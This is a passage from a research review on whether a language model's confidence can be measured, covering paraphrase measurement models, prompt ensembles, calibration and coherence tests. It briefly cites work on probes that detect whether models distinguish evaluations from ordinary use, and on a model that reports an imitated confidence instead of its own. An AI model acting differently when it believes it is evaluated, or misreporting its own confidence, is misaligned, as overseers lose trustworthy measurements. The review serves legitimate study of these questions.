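They estimated the offsets and loadings on some cases, then used one group of outputs to predict the others on new cases. For the most capable language models, the predictions ranked pairs of outputs correctly about 80 to 95% of the time and explained roughly 60 to 90% of the variance. The less capable models scored much lower. Because the method can fail in this way, its success with the better models is more informative than a gain from averaging. Adding another latent dimension, or fitting a separate rising curve to each output, produced no detectable improvement.

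In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder predicted decisions in an area or framing that they had left out when fitting. A framing is a way of describing the same choice, for example as a bet instead of a probability threshold. For the best language models, the predictions still explained about 60 to 80% of the variance. A flexible statistical model that had only fitted the peculiarities of each prompt would probably not predict this well.

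The responses alone don't determine the zero point or unit of the latent belief, so Smolin and Wilder fixed both by assuming that the numerical probability equals the latent belief on average. If a language model's stated probabilities are systematically too high, the estimated latent beliefs will be too high by the same amount. The yes-or-no decisions provide a partial check on this assumption. A risk-neutral agent should accept a bet that gains two points or loses one at any credence above one in three, so the language model should switch to accepting at a latent belief of about 0.33. GPT-5.6 Terra's switching points were fairly close to the instructed ones. Weaker language models often needed a higher latent belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision in another framing, although this could be risk aversion.

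These results don't show that token probabilities behave the same way. Every prompt asked the language model to reason before it answered, and the data are single sampled answers. The reasoning could create some of the agreement if the language model works out a probability in writing each time and then applies the instructed rule to it. The latent belief may also change from run to run. Smolin and Wilder had two language models write five pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per area, then asked for a probability five times after each piece. Differences between the pieces of reasoning typically explained about half of the variance in the stated probabilities for a case. That variation would be noise in the measurement model, but it may be a real change in what the language model believes after different reasoning.

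An earlier method, PromptEval, uses similar mathematics for a different purpose. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, wanted to know how a language model's accuracy varies across many prompt templates without running every question with every template. In its simplest form, their formula is

P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(t_j − d_i)))

where t_j depends on the template and d_i on the question. All the loadings are equal, so a template can make right answers more or less common but can't change how strongly they depend on the question. For the cost of running the exam benchmark MMLU twice with a single template, they could accurately estimate how accuracy was distributed over 100 templates.

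PromptEval estimates a language model's accuracy under each template, which is what somebody comparing language models wants, but it doesn't estimate credence. The data record whether answers matched the key, so d_i is how hard question i is for the language model. A language model that confidently gives the same wrong answer under every template would look the same in these data as one that is unsure and picks various wrong answers.

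In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) treat prompts as indicators in the sense used here. They had language models rate texts and images under an original prompt, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. Each prompt has its own loading and its own thresholds between ratings, but all four share one latent value for each item rated. Choi and colleagues call this value the item's genuine quality, but the equations would be the same if it were called the judge's opinion of the item. If a judge overrates long summaries under all four prompts, its latent values for those summaries will be too high.

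### Fits to token probabilities

Several studies have applied related models to token probabilities, but none has tested one language model on many questions with many paraphrases of each, which is the design needed to estimate credence. Takayama and Shimizu fitted an item response model to the probabilities that language models gave to the correct options in MMLU. The language models are the test-takers, so the latent values are their abilities. When Takayama and Shimizu added right-or-wrong records from another leaderboard, the estimated abilities shifted systematically between the two ways of running the test. Estimates of the same ability can therefore differ between procedures, much as estimates of the same credence might differ between prompts.

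Liu and Chu's variance analysis is closer to the measurement model in one respect, because it crosses templates with questions. It amounts to that model with all loadings equal, but it does not test whether a single latent value explains what the templates share.

*The Masked Advantage* (2026), a study of cultural knowledge in different languages, suggests that token probabilities may be poorly suited to such models. It compared two item response models, one that used the share of probability on the answer options and a simpler one that used only whether the answer was right. The simpler model predicted held-out responses better, which the paper attributes to option probabilities being noisy and poorly calibrated. If so, we should expect a lot of noise in the measurement model. But the study used the probabilities to estimate ability, so it doesn't show that paraphrases fail to share a latent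 value.

### Prompts that disagree

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg found almost no agreement between three ways of asking small language models how confident they are. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested five versions of Qwen2.5, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on factual and mathematical questions. Format A asked for a confidence from 0 to 100. Format B offered five labels from "certain" to "no idea". Format C let the language model answer or pass, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for a pass. Before running the study, they wrote down that a stable underlying confidence would require rank correlations of at least 0.60 between the formats. The results were far lower:

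| Formats | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.126 |
| A and C | −0.069 |
| B and C | 0.247 |

Taken at face value, these correlations rule out even a three-prompt version of the measurement model. With standardised data, the square of format A's loading would have to be 0.126 × (−0.069) / 0.247 = −0.035, and a square can't be negative. But −0.069 is close to zero, and the formula is only approximate for rank correlations, so a more cautious reading is that format A measured almost nothing. The language models' stated confidence was 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 responses, which leaves little variation for the other formats to correlate with.

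That ceiling doesn't explain the low correlation between formats B and C, or why the language models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of at least 90. Answering has a positive expected score whenever the probability of being right is above two-thirds, so someone with a credence of 0.9 should never pass. The language models may have been too small to follow the scoring rule, in which case format C is a poor measure of their confidence. Small language models also did badly in the study by Smolin and Wilder, so the two sets of results are compatible. Ghosh and colleagues compared verbal formats, which differ much more from each other than paraphrases of a single question do, and we can't infer from their correlations how token probabilities would behave.

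Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found a similar dependence on wording in probes that use a language model's internal activations to measure whether it distinguishes evaluations from ordinary use. To build a probe, one subtracts the average activations on prompts that look like ordinary use from the average on prompts that announce an evaluation. The probe's score is how well this difference separates labelled examples of the two kinds. Noël wrote six evaluation framings and six ordinary-use framings and combined them into 36 pairs, called wrappers, while keeping the task text identical.

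The generalisability coefficient measures how much of the observed difference between language models would carry over to another choice of wrapper and examples. It runs from 0 to 1, and for a single wrapper it was 0.018. Adding any number of examples would raise it only to 0.021, while adding wrappers could raise it to 0.541. The wrappers also ranked the language models in different orders, which the measurement model with positive loadings allows only as a result of noise. But the main analysis covered four language models from one family, and their average scores over all the wrappers differed by only 0.023, so there may have been little difference to detect. The result is a reason for caution when comparing language models with one prompt, but it doesn't measure how consistently a language model's credences in different propositions show up across prompts.

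Measurements of preferences and personality depend on the prompt in much the same way. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked language models about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down, in five different formats. With all five formats, the coefficient for how a language model ranks the outcomes was 0.348, and reaching 0.80 would take about 38 formats. In *The Unsampled Truth* (Schwager, Hau and colleagues, 2026), 13 small language models answered personality questionnaires while playing different characters. On many items, changes to the prompt that kept its meaning explained more of the variation in the answers than the choice of character did. These studies bear on credence only by analogy, because a language model could have stable credences without stable preferences or a stable personality.

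### A common factor without a common belief

Even if token probabilities across paraphrases fitted the measurement model perfectly, the latent value might not be a credence. It is whatever varies from question to question and affects all the prompts, which could instead be the difficulty of the question. For example, if each reading is the probability that the language model's own answer is right, and readings fall whenever a question looks obscure, they will fall together under every wording even if the language model has no view about the particular answer.

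Differences in difficulty can make two measures of confidence agree. Ghosh and colleagues found that, across all their tests, the confidence that language models stated had a correlation of only 0.086 with what probes read from the models' internal activations. After the researchers calibrated both measures separately for each combination of model and question type, the correlation rose to 0.83. They attribute most of this increase to differences in difficulty between the combinations. Calibration moves both measures towards the actual accuracy for each combination, so both are higher for easier combinations even if they differ on individual questions.

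Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, show that a strong common factor can arise even when the answers don't come from a single believer. They asked 20 language models from several developers to say yes or no to whether they could answer each question in six benchmarks. They then estimated the tetrachoric correlation between each pair of language models, which treats each yes or no as the result of comparing a hidden continuous signal with a threshold. Two language models can therefore be perfectly correlated even if one says "yes" much more often. The analysis has the same form as the measurement model, with language models in place of prompts and thresholds in place of offsets.

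On general-knowledge questions, one factor explained about 55% of the variance in the hidden signals. The fit was far from perfect, and there was no clear single factor on mathematics and scientific programming. Moran and Whiting interpret the general-knowledge factor as a shared tendency to find the same questions hard, with a separate threshold for each language model. The 20 language models can't share a single credence, so one strong factor doesn't establish that a single credence is behind it.

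The common factor was only a moderate guide to actual difficulty. On the general-knowledge questions, it correlated at 0.591 with a similar factor for right and wrong answers. The correlation fell to 0.230 among the questions where the language models disagreed substantially about both. Some fall is inevitable, because leaving out the easiest and hardest questions reduces the variation in both factors. But the low figure fits Moran and Whiting's suggestion that the models respond to surface features such as length and vocabulary.

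The language models' own answers also added little information to the group's answers. Moran and Whiting repeated the same confidence question 20 times for each of seven combinations of language model and benchmark. In six of the seven, the average answer of all the language models predicted which questions a model would get right better than that model's own repeated answers did. This comparison favours the group, because averaging over different language models removes more noise than repeating one prompt. Still, the result suggests that much of the apparent self-knowledge is knowledge of which questions are hard for language models in general.

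The frequency of words in the training text could have the same effect as difficulty. Suppose a language model is more inclined to say "Yes" when a statement contains familiar names, and write c_i for its credence in log-odds and f_i for the effect of familiarity. If the two always combine in the same proportion, the measurement model becomes

x_ij = a_j + b_j (c_i + f_i) + e_ij

This model has only one latent value, c_i + f_i, so the tetrad equalities still hold. They would hold even if c_i were the same for every question and all the variation came from familiarity. They would fail only if the weight of familiarity relative to credence differed between prompts. Testing the equalities can therefore show that the prompts share more than one quantity, but not that a single shared quantity is a belief.

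Testing several language models with the same paraphrases would separate some of these explanations. One could fit a factor shared by all the language models and a separate factor for each language model that appears across all its prompts. Moran and Whiting's main analysis can't do this because it uses one answer per question from each language model, so it can't distinguish a lasting difference between language models from an effect of the wording. If the separate factors were negligible, difficulty or familiarity might explain all the agreement, but the language models might also believe the same things because they learned from similar text. If the separate factors were large, each might reflect how often particular names appeared in that language model's training text.

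## Whether the pooled number estimates the truth or the credence

Researchers usually judge prompt ensembles by accuracy or calibration. Both measures compare the ensemble's output with the right answers, so choosing an ensemble this way tunes it to estimate the truth. The ensemble will also estimate the model's credence well if that credence is well calibrated and the prompts add no further information about which answers are right. Neither condition is safe to assume, and fitting the prompts' weights to labelled data makes the second less likely to hold.

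### A model that is confidently wrong

Suppose somebody asks a model whether Napoleon was unusually short. He wasn't, though many people believe he was. Three prompts give "Yes" probabilities of 0.85, 0.90 and 0.80. If the model's credence is 0.85, the mean recovers it exactly, but the mean's Brier score is 0.72, worse than the 0.25 for an uninformed guess of 0.5.

A fourth prompt might ask how an expert on the period would answer. If its reading is 0.20, the mean falls to 0.69 and the Brier score to 0.47. This is a large improvement, but it doesn't show that the model's credence was lower than the first three readings indicated, because the score is the same whether or not the model believes the misconception. The model may believe it and also be able to predict that historians would reject it. The fourth reading is then about a different proposition and doesn't belong in the ensemble. Or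 the model may not believe it, and the first three prompts bring out what people usually write about Napoleon.

If Napoleon had been short, adding the same prompt would have worsened the score from 0.02 to 0.10, even though the readings, and presumably the credence, would have been the same.

Keeling and Street distinguish measuring a model's credences from eliciting calibrated probabilities. A calibrated probability, whatever its source, is enough for someone who only wants to know how far to trust an answer. But many of the researchers they discuss want models to be honest about their own internal states, which requires knowing what those states are. Keeling and Street quote Lin and colleagues, who say that a model could be calibrated "by simply imitating a calibrated individual". Such a model would do well on every test of calibration, but it would report the imitated individual's confidence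 instead of its own.

### Weights from agreement between prompts

*Ask Me Anything* (Arora, Narayan and colleagues, 2022) sets its weights without labelled data, although the goal is to estimate the correct label. The model turns each input into a question and then answers it. For the claim that John went to the park, the question might be "Did John go to the park?" or "Who went to the park?" Three to six such chains of prompts each produce a vote on the label. A procedure called weak supervision then weights the votes using estimates of how accurate each chain is and which chains tend to make the same mistakes.

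It may seem impossible to estimate accuracy without knowing any right answers, but the rates at which prompts agree are enough under certain assumptions. In a simple case, three prompts answer yes-or-no questions, each is right more than half the time whichever answer is correct, and their errors are independent. If prompt i is right with probability q_i, write a_i = 2q_i − 1. Prompts i and j then agree with probability

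(1 + a_i a_j) / 2

Suppose prompts 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The three products a_i a_j are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so

a_1 = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8

and prompt 1 must be right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% and 70% for the other two. Arora and colleagues used a more general version that allows for errors that aren't independent.

Like the measurement model for log-odds, this method recovers whatever the prompts have in common, which may not be the truth. Suppose all the questions concern popular misconceptions, and the three prompts give the popular answer 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. They would agree with each other as often as if the popular answers were correct, so the method would estimate their accuracies at 90%, 80% and 70%, when they are really 10%, 20% and 30%. A fourth prompt that usually gave the correct answer would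 appear less accurate than guessing, because it would usually disagree with the others.

For a confidently wrong model, weak supervision may therefore recover the model's usual answer instead of the correct one. Its output is then more relevant to the model's beliefs than its stated target suggests, but it still isn't a credence. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 in "Yes" and answers "Yes" to all three prompts. If each prompt is 80% accurate and their errors are independent, the estimated probability of "Yes" is 0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³) = 0.98. That is a reasonable estimate of the probability that the label is "Yes", but it is far above the model's credence of 0.6.

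Most of the accuracy gained in 2022 came from asking better questions rather than from combining the answers. GPT-J's published results over 20 benchmarks average 48% accuracy with ordinary prompts containing three worked examples, 60% for the average question-and-answer chain, and 64% after combining the chains. (The 60% figure is a little low because some chains could abstain.) GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, matched or beat the published results of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 15 of the 20 benchmarks. Weak supervision beat a majority vote by up to 8.7 points and never trailed it by more than one point.

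Arora and colleagues chose the question format because it raised accuracy. On one entailment task, GPT-J scored 22% when told to pick from a fixed list of outputs and 83% when asked an ordinary question. Accuracy is probably some guide to the model's credence here, since the 22% more likely reflects a confusing format than firm false beliefs. But prompts that work properly share many errors. Among questions that at least one of two prompts got wrong, both were wrong about 40% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if each prompt were 60% accurate and their errors were independent.

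### Weights from labelled questions

Tonolini, Aletras and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Prompt Ensembles*, took a weighted average of the probabilities from several equivalent task instructions, and estimated the weights from a small labelled validation set. They used variational inference, a method for approximating the result of Bayes' rule. In the textbook case, with equal weights to begin with and an exact answer, the weight of prompt i is proportional to the probability it gave to all the right answers together:

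w_i ∝ Π_j P(right answer to example j | prompt i)

Applied to the Napoleon claim, this rule soon gives the three original prompts almost no weight. They gave the right answer, "No", probabilities of 0.15, 0.10 and 0.20, while the expert prompt gave it 0.80. After one labelled claim with these readings, the expert prompt has a weight of 0.64. After three, its weight is 0.98, and the pooled reading for a similar new claim is 0.21, with a Brier score of 0.05. That reading comes almost entirely from the expert prompt, which is the furthest of the four from the model's credence if the model does believe the misconception.

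This example is more extreme than the published method, because a prompt about experts might not count as equivalent to the others, but the same principle applies to milder differences in wording. According to *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025), a higher weight means the prompt gave more accurate or confident predictions on the validation data. The weights are Bayesian in the sense that they represent the researcher's degrees of belief in each prompt as a predictor, given the labels, rather than the model's degrees of belief about Napoleon.

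Tonolini and colleagues reported that their method was significantly better calibrated than several others on various classification tasks, both with and without worked examples. In a later paper, *Calibrating MLLM-as-a-judge via Multimodal Bayesian Prompt Ensembles*, Slyman, Tanjim and colleagues (2025) used models to judge which of two generated images was better, and let the prompt weights depend on what the images looked like. Accuracy and calibration both improved. Accuracy here means agreement with human annotators, so the pooled number estimates what the annotators preferred. If the model's preferences consistently differed from theirs, the method would give more weight to the prompts under which its answers reflected those preferences least.

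*Textual Bayes* treats prompts as parameters of a statistical model and uses a small training set to infer which are plausible. This is a sensible way to represent uncertainty about which prompt to use. But when used to estimate the model's credence, it has the same limitation, because the training set contains the right answers, not the model's opinions.

### An ensemble for finding factual errors

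Chandler, Surve and Su (2024), in *Detecting Errors through Ensembling Prompts (DEEP)*, used labels at every stage. Their prompts asked GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 for yes-or-no votes on whether a summary was consistent with its source. They tried 16 ways of combining these votes, each trained on datasets other than the one being tested. They then applied Platt scaling, also fitted on the other datasets.

They also used labels to choose the prompts. One of their two selection algorithms repeatedly drops the prompt that contributes least to predicting the label. The other prefers prompts that predict the label well but correlate little with those already selected. Avoiding correlated prompts makes sense for forecasting, because a prompt that duplicates another adds no information. But it is nearly the opposite of what measuring a credence requires, since agreement between prompts is the main evidence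 that they measure the same thing.

The table compares balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on sound summaries and the accuracy on flawed ones.

| Balanced accuracy (%) | AggreFact | HaluEval | TofuEval, interviews | TofuEval, meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single prompt | 69.1 | 72.7 | 66.6 | 73.2 |
| Majority vote of five prompts | 69.6 | 70.4 | 64.3 | 73.7 |
| Best of the 16 combinations, five prompts | 71.9 | 74.1 | 66.3 | 79.4 |

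The best combination beat the best single prompt on three of the four datasets. Both sets of scores are biased upward, because they come from whichever prompt or combination did best on the test data. The improvement over the best earlier methods was statistically significant only on HaluEval.

Platt scaling made a clearer difference. A weak-supervision model, the combination that most often performed best, had a calibration error on AggreFact of 14.7% with three prompts and 23.8% with five. Scaling reduced these to 4.1% and 4.7%. The error probably grew with more prompts because the model treated shared mistakes as independent evidence. If five prompts are each right 70% of the time and all agree, treating them as independent gives a 99% probability that their answer is right. If they are near-copies, the correct probability is close to 70%. A naive Bayes combination, which explicitly assumes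 independence, also got worse as prompts were added, from 9.2% with three to 21.5% with nine.

GPT-4's answers to one of the prompts come close to a real case of a confidently wrong model. The prompt instructed GPT-4 to answer "SUPPORTED" only if it was "100 percent confident". On HaluEval, where half of the summaries were flawed, GPT-4 gave that answer for 96.5% of the sound summaries and about 53% of the flawed ones, so its "SUPPORTED" answers were right only 64% of the time. A well-calibrated correction should turn that verdict into 0.64. The labels fit equally well whether GPT-4 was following the instruction or ignoring it. If it was following the instruction, its credence was close to 1 and 0.64 is a poor estimate of it, but if it was ignoring the instruction, we can learn little about its credence from the verdict.

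### Good scores and unstable confidence

If a good score meant that a method was measuring credence, methods with good scores should also give similar numbers when only the wording of the prompt changes. Xia and colleagues tested this in *Calibration Is Not Enough* and found almost no relationship. These are some of their results on Natural Questions, averaged over the models they tested:

| Method | Brier score | AUROC | Standard deviation across prompts | Sensitivity to meaning |
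|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Token probability after Platt scaling | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Probe trained on internal activations | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| P(IK) | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Separate network trained on labelled answers | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Sensitivity to meaning compares how much confidence differs between answers with different meanings to how much it differs between answers with the same meaning.

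Three of these methods have a Brier score of 0.27, but their standard deviations across prompts range from 0.01 to 0.13. Over all methods, models and datasets, the rank correlation between stability across prompts and the Brier score was 0.02. The correlation between stability and calibration error was −0.10, so better-calibrated methods were only slightly more stable. An earlier version of the study, with fewer methods, found a moderate relationship between stability and the Brier score, so the result depends partly on the choice of methods.

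Stability alone isn't evidence of a credence. Platt scaling made the token probabilities about five times less variable across prompts, but also about five times less sensitive to a change of meaning. It seems to have shrunk all the differences together, which is consistent with the unchanged AUROC. P(IK) assigns the same confidence to every answer to a question, because it predicts whether the model will answer correctly without using the answer itself. Somebody with a credence of 0.9 that the capital of Australia is Canberra can't also have a credence of 0.9 that it is Sydney. The separate network has the best Brier score in the table, but it learned from the answer key which answers were likely to be correct.

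### When a better score means a better estimate of credence

Someone who believes that models have credences can reply that this separates truth and credence too sharply. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting text, and much of what people write is true, so a model must get many facts right to predict it well. If a model forms credences in this way, they should track the truth fairly well, and a method that removes noise from the readings should bring the readings closer to both the credence and the truth.

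Algebra shows when this works. Let c be the model's credence, ĉ an estimate of it, and y the outcome, coded 1 or 0. The Brier score of the estimate is

(ĉ − y)² = (ĉ − c)² + (c − y)² + 2(ĉ − c)(c − y)

The first term on the right is the squared error in estimating the credence. The second is the Brier score of the credence itself, which is the same for every estimator. If the last term averages to zero over many questions, the estimator with the best Brier score is also closest to the credence.

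The last term averages to zero if the estimate differs from the credence only by random noise unrelated to the credence or the truth. The reply is then right even for a model that is often confidently wrong. But the gain from removing such noise may be small. Averaging the three original Napoleon readings improved on their average Brier score by less than 0.002, whereas adding the expert prompt improved the score by 0.25.

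If a method changes the readings systematically, for instance by pulling them all towards 0.5, a better score shows that it measures credence better only if the model's credences are also well calibrated. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.9 in each of a group of answers, of which only 70% are right. A prompt that returns 0.9 has an expected Brier score of 0.25, while one that makes the model hedge and return 0.7 has a better score of 0.21. Choosing by score therefore selects the second prompt, although its reading is 0.2 below the model's credence.

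Even when a model's credences are calibrated, pooling can improve the Brier score while moving the estimate away from the credence, if a prompt adds information about the truth. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.85 in each of 100 claims, and 85 of them are true, so the model is perfectly calibrated. Three ordinary prompts return 0.85 every time, for a Brier score of 0.128. An expert prompt is then added to the average, and it returns 0.20 for 15 of the claims and 0.85 for the rest. If those 15 are chosen at random, the expected score gets slightly worse, at 0.131. If they are exactly the false ones, the score improves to 0.090. The pooled number differs from the credence by the same amount in both cases.

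A model that can pick out the 15 false claims may already know that they are false, in which case its credence in them was never 0.85. But a network can contain information without using it as a belief. Keeling and Street make this point about probes that predict from a model's activations whether statements are true. The probes would also work if the activations encoded desires that happened to correlate with the truth. Showing that the 0.20 is the model's credence would require evidence that it affects what the model does elsewhere.

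The pre-training argument is also weakest for common misconceptions, the cases that matter most to the objection. People often repeat these false claims, so predicting text accurately does not particularly require the model to have a low credence in them.

Selecting or weighting prompts by their scores makes the problem worse because it favours prompts for which the last term is strongly negative, which are those whose readings differ from the credence in the direction of the right answer. Some prompts will have done this by luck, and testing them on new questions will show it. But a prompt that reliably moves readings towards the truth will also do well on new questions, so a held-out test can't show whether it also moves them away from the model's credence.

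Fixing the prompts and weighting them equally before looking at any labels avoids this kind of selection. Cox and colleagues did roughly this, using labels only to test the result. They treat prompt sensitivity as a generalisation error, meaning that what a model has learned for one wording doesn't fully carry over to another. But even with equal weights, a better score can be ambiguous. If a model's answers vary more between wordings on questions it gets wrong, averaging will tend to lower its confidence most on those questions. This would improve the score whether the model is less sure of its wrong answers or only less consistent about them.

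## Tests of a credence that do not rely on accuracy

A model can have credences and still be wrong about a great deal, so a confidently wrong model should be able to pass a test for credences. We expect even an inaccurate credence to be consistent with the model's other credences and to influence what the model does. Experiments that alter a model's internal activations give fairly good evidence that something like confidence influences its choices. The evidence on whether its credences are consistent is harder to interpret, because noisy measurements and ordinary factual mistakes can both look like inconsistency.

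### Four criteria for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose criteria for deciding whether a representation inside a language model counts as a belief. They look inside the model because the standard ways of measuring a person's credences don't work well on language models. One such way is to pay people for accurate forecasts, but a model can't receive money and might not care about it if it could.

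The criteria are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. An accurate representation is mostly right about settled facts that the model should have learned. A coherent one roughly obeys the laws of logic and probability, and stays the same across sentences that mean the same thing. A uniform one has the same form across subjects, so a method for reading it from sentences about cities also works for sentences about numbers. A representation meets the criterion of use if the model's output depends on it. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

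Accuracy is on the list because true beliefs should help explain why models perform so well, but it isn't sufficient. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained to detect true statements from a model's activations. The probes were right about common facts more than 80% of the time, but adding negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" reduced their accuracy to between 40% and 60%. Coherence isn't sufficient either, because a representation of what most Westerners believe could be about as coherent as one of what the model believes.

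An average over prompts automatically meets one part of the coherence criterion, because it gives a single number for all the wordings it covers. But it can't directly meet the criterion of use. Each prompt is a separate run of the model, and someone outside the model computes the average afterwards, so the average never influences an answer. It can at most estimate something that does influence the model's answers.

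### Coherence on two-step questions

Matta and colleagues define the credence they test for as a single probability distribution over possible states of the world. The credence in an answer is the total probability of the states in which that answer is right. Because every question is about the same states, credences in related answers constrain each other, even across separate conversations. Someone whose credences break these constraints could accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money.

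Their main tests used Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open reasoning model, with three measures of confidence: its stated confidence, its P(True) reading, and the share of 16 sampled answers that agreed. The sampling measure did far better than the other two. Its AUROC was 0.83, compared with 0.56 for stated confidence and 0.60 for P(True), and its calibration error was 0.25, compared with 0.78 and 0.70.

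The stated confidences and P(True) readings were nearly all close to 0 or 1, which made them look more coherent on some tests than they were. For example, if every reading is 1, the confidence in two claims together equals the product of the separate confidences, as it should. But the credences in a question's different answers should add up to one, and the totals exceeded one by about 5 for stated confidence and 4 for P(True). Sampling always passes this test because it uses the shares of different answers, which add up to one.

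The entailment test used questions that take two steps to answer, such as "What is the capital of the country where Ana was born?" If Ana was born in Kazakhstan, the second step is "What is the capital of Kazakhstan?" Anyone who can answer the full question can presumably answer the second step, so confidence in the second step should be at least as high. The sampling measure gave lower confidence in the second step on 31.0% of questions. It also violated the product rule, by 0.257 on average.

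The 31% is weaker evidence of incoherence than it looks, because the test supplies the correct answer to the first step and the model may have believed something else. Suppose Ana was born in Kazakhstan, but the model is 90% sure that she was born in France and certain that the capital of France is Paris. Its credence in "Paris" for the full question is then 0.9. If it is only 60% sure of the capital of Kazakhstan, the test records a violation, even though its credences are coherent and its only mistake is about where Ana was born. The product rule test has the same problem, so both tests depend partly on accuracy. A cleaner test would compare "Ana was born in France and plays chess" with "Ana was born in France", because the first claim entails the second whatever the model believes about Ana.

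Sampling noise also creates violations. If the model's credences are 0.7 for the full question and 0.8 for the second step, the shares from 16 samples of each will be in the wrong order about a fifth of the time. Noise could explain many of the small violations, though Matta and colleagues report that the drops in confidence were often substantial.

They acknowledge that a violation can come from incoherent beliefs or from a measure that fails to reflect the beliefs. They propose blaming the beliefs only when the measure gives the same result for different wordings. By this standard, we can't blame the beliefs here, since rewording a simple factual question shifted the sampling measure by 0.163 on average. Matta and colleagues nevertheless describe the violations as failures of the model.

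The same tests on other models used smaller samples. Five of these models had entailment violation rates between 14% and 40%, but the standard errors imply that each rate comes from at most 40 questions. In the Llama family, sensitivity to wording increased with size, from 0.25 for the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.63 for the 70-billion-parameter model. This may be because a very small model's answers vary widely under every wording, so its confidence is consistently low.

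According to the abstract, common interventions improve calibration but leave the structural violations unchanged. In the detailed results, however, better calibration can come with either smaller or larger violations. Step-by-step reasoning improved Llama-3-8B's calibration and reduced its departure from the product rule by 41%, from 0.244 to 0.144, but hardly changed its sensitivity to wording. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, additional RLHF lowered the calibration error from 0.365 to 0.325 but increased the departure from the product rule by 15%. It also reduced the AUROC from 0.591 to 0.498, which is no better than chance.

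### An identity in which noise cancels

Research on human judgment offers a test of coherence that random noise doesn't bias. Take two claims A and B. Let a be the probability that both are true, b the probability that only A is true, and c the probability that only B is true. Then

P(A) = a + b, P(B) = a + c, P(A and B) = a, P(A or B) = a + b + c

and therefore

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

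Suppose each reading is a coherent credence plus an error that averages zero. The four errors can make the total positive or negative for any one pair of claims, but over many pairs it should average zero. If each reading has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the total has a standard deviation of 0.2, and its average over 400 pairs has a standard error of 0.01. An average of 0.05 would then be strong evidence against coherent credences with this kind of noise. Noise doesn't average out in a count of entailment violations, because noise in one question can't cancel a violation in another.

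A bias that makes every reading 0.1 too high also cancels, because the test adds two readings and subtracts two. A model that returned 0.99 for every claim would pass as well, so a pass means little unless the readings vary from claim to claim.

A bias that is constant in log-odds, the kind contextual calibration removes, doesn't cancel in the sum P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B), which is 0 for a coherent model. If A and B are independent and the model has a credence of 0.5 in each, its credence is 0.25 that both are true and 0.75 that at least one is. A bias towards "Yes" that adds 1 to every log-odds changes the readings to 0.731 for A and for B, 0.475 for both and 0.891 for at least one. The sum is then 0.096, so a coherent model looks incoherent because of how we measured its credences.

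This sensitivity could be useful because, if we assume that the credences obey the laws of probability, we can use those laws to determine the level of a credence, which agreement between paraphrases can't do. If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.731 both for a claim and for its negation, the average of the two log-odds is 1, which we take as the model's lean toward "Yes". Subtracting this lean from each log-odds gives a probability of 0.5 for both. The "N/A" correction assumes that the model should be indifferent when the question is missing, whereas this one assumes that the lean is equally strong for a claim and its negation.

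The scale can be fixed in a similar way. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.2 that each of two people was the director, and so 0.4 that one of them was. If its readings double all the log-odds, they become 0.059, 0.059 and 0.308, and the first two no longer add up to the third. Halving the log-odds restores the sum. Only the lean and the scale have to be chosen, so thousands of related claims would be a demanding test of whether any choice makes the readings coherent.

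### Can averaging restore coherence?

If the readings under each prompt are coherent, their arithmetic mean (the linear pool) is coherent too, provided that the same prompts cover every claim, because averaging preserves the sums that coherence requires. Averaging the log-odds can break those sums. Suppose one prompt gives three rival answers probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and another gives 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Averaging the log-odds gives 0.4 for each of the first two answers, so coherence requires 0.8 for "the first or the second". But both prompts give that claim 0.9, so its average is also 0.9.

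Averaging can also make incoherent readings coherent. Suppose one prompt gives 0.7 for "A and B" and 0.6 for A, which is incoherent, and another gives 0.5 and 0.8. The averages are 0.6 and 0.7, so "A and B" is no longer rated more probable than A. This would correct an error if the first pair was a noisy measurement of coherent credences, but it would be misleading if the model really has inconsistent opinions that depend on the wording.

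Tracking violations as the number of prompts grows could partly distinguish these cases. If the credences are coherent at 0.7 and 0.8 and each reading has an independent error of 0.1, readings from single prompts fall in the wrong order 24% of the time, and averages over ten prompts only about 1%. If the violation rate levelled off well above zero, either the credences would be incoherent or the prompts would share a bias. Matta and colleagues compared paraphrases but did not report the violation rate after averaging over them.

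### Changing a model's confidence

A credence should affect what a model does as well as what it says about its confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each, then repeated the questions with a fifth option for abstaining. They measured GPT-4o's confidence on the first pass by its token probabilities after temperature scaling. Each 0.1 increase in that confidence lowered the chance of abstaining on the second pass by about 12 percentage points. Confidence predicted abstention much better than question difficulty did, although it left most of the variation unexplained.

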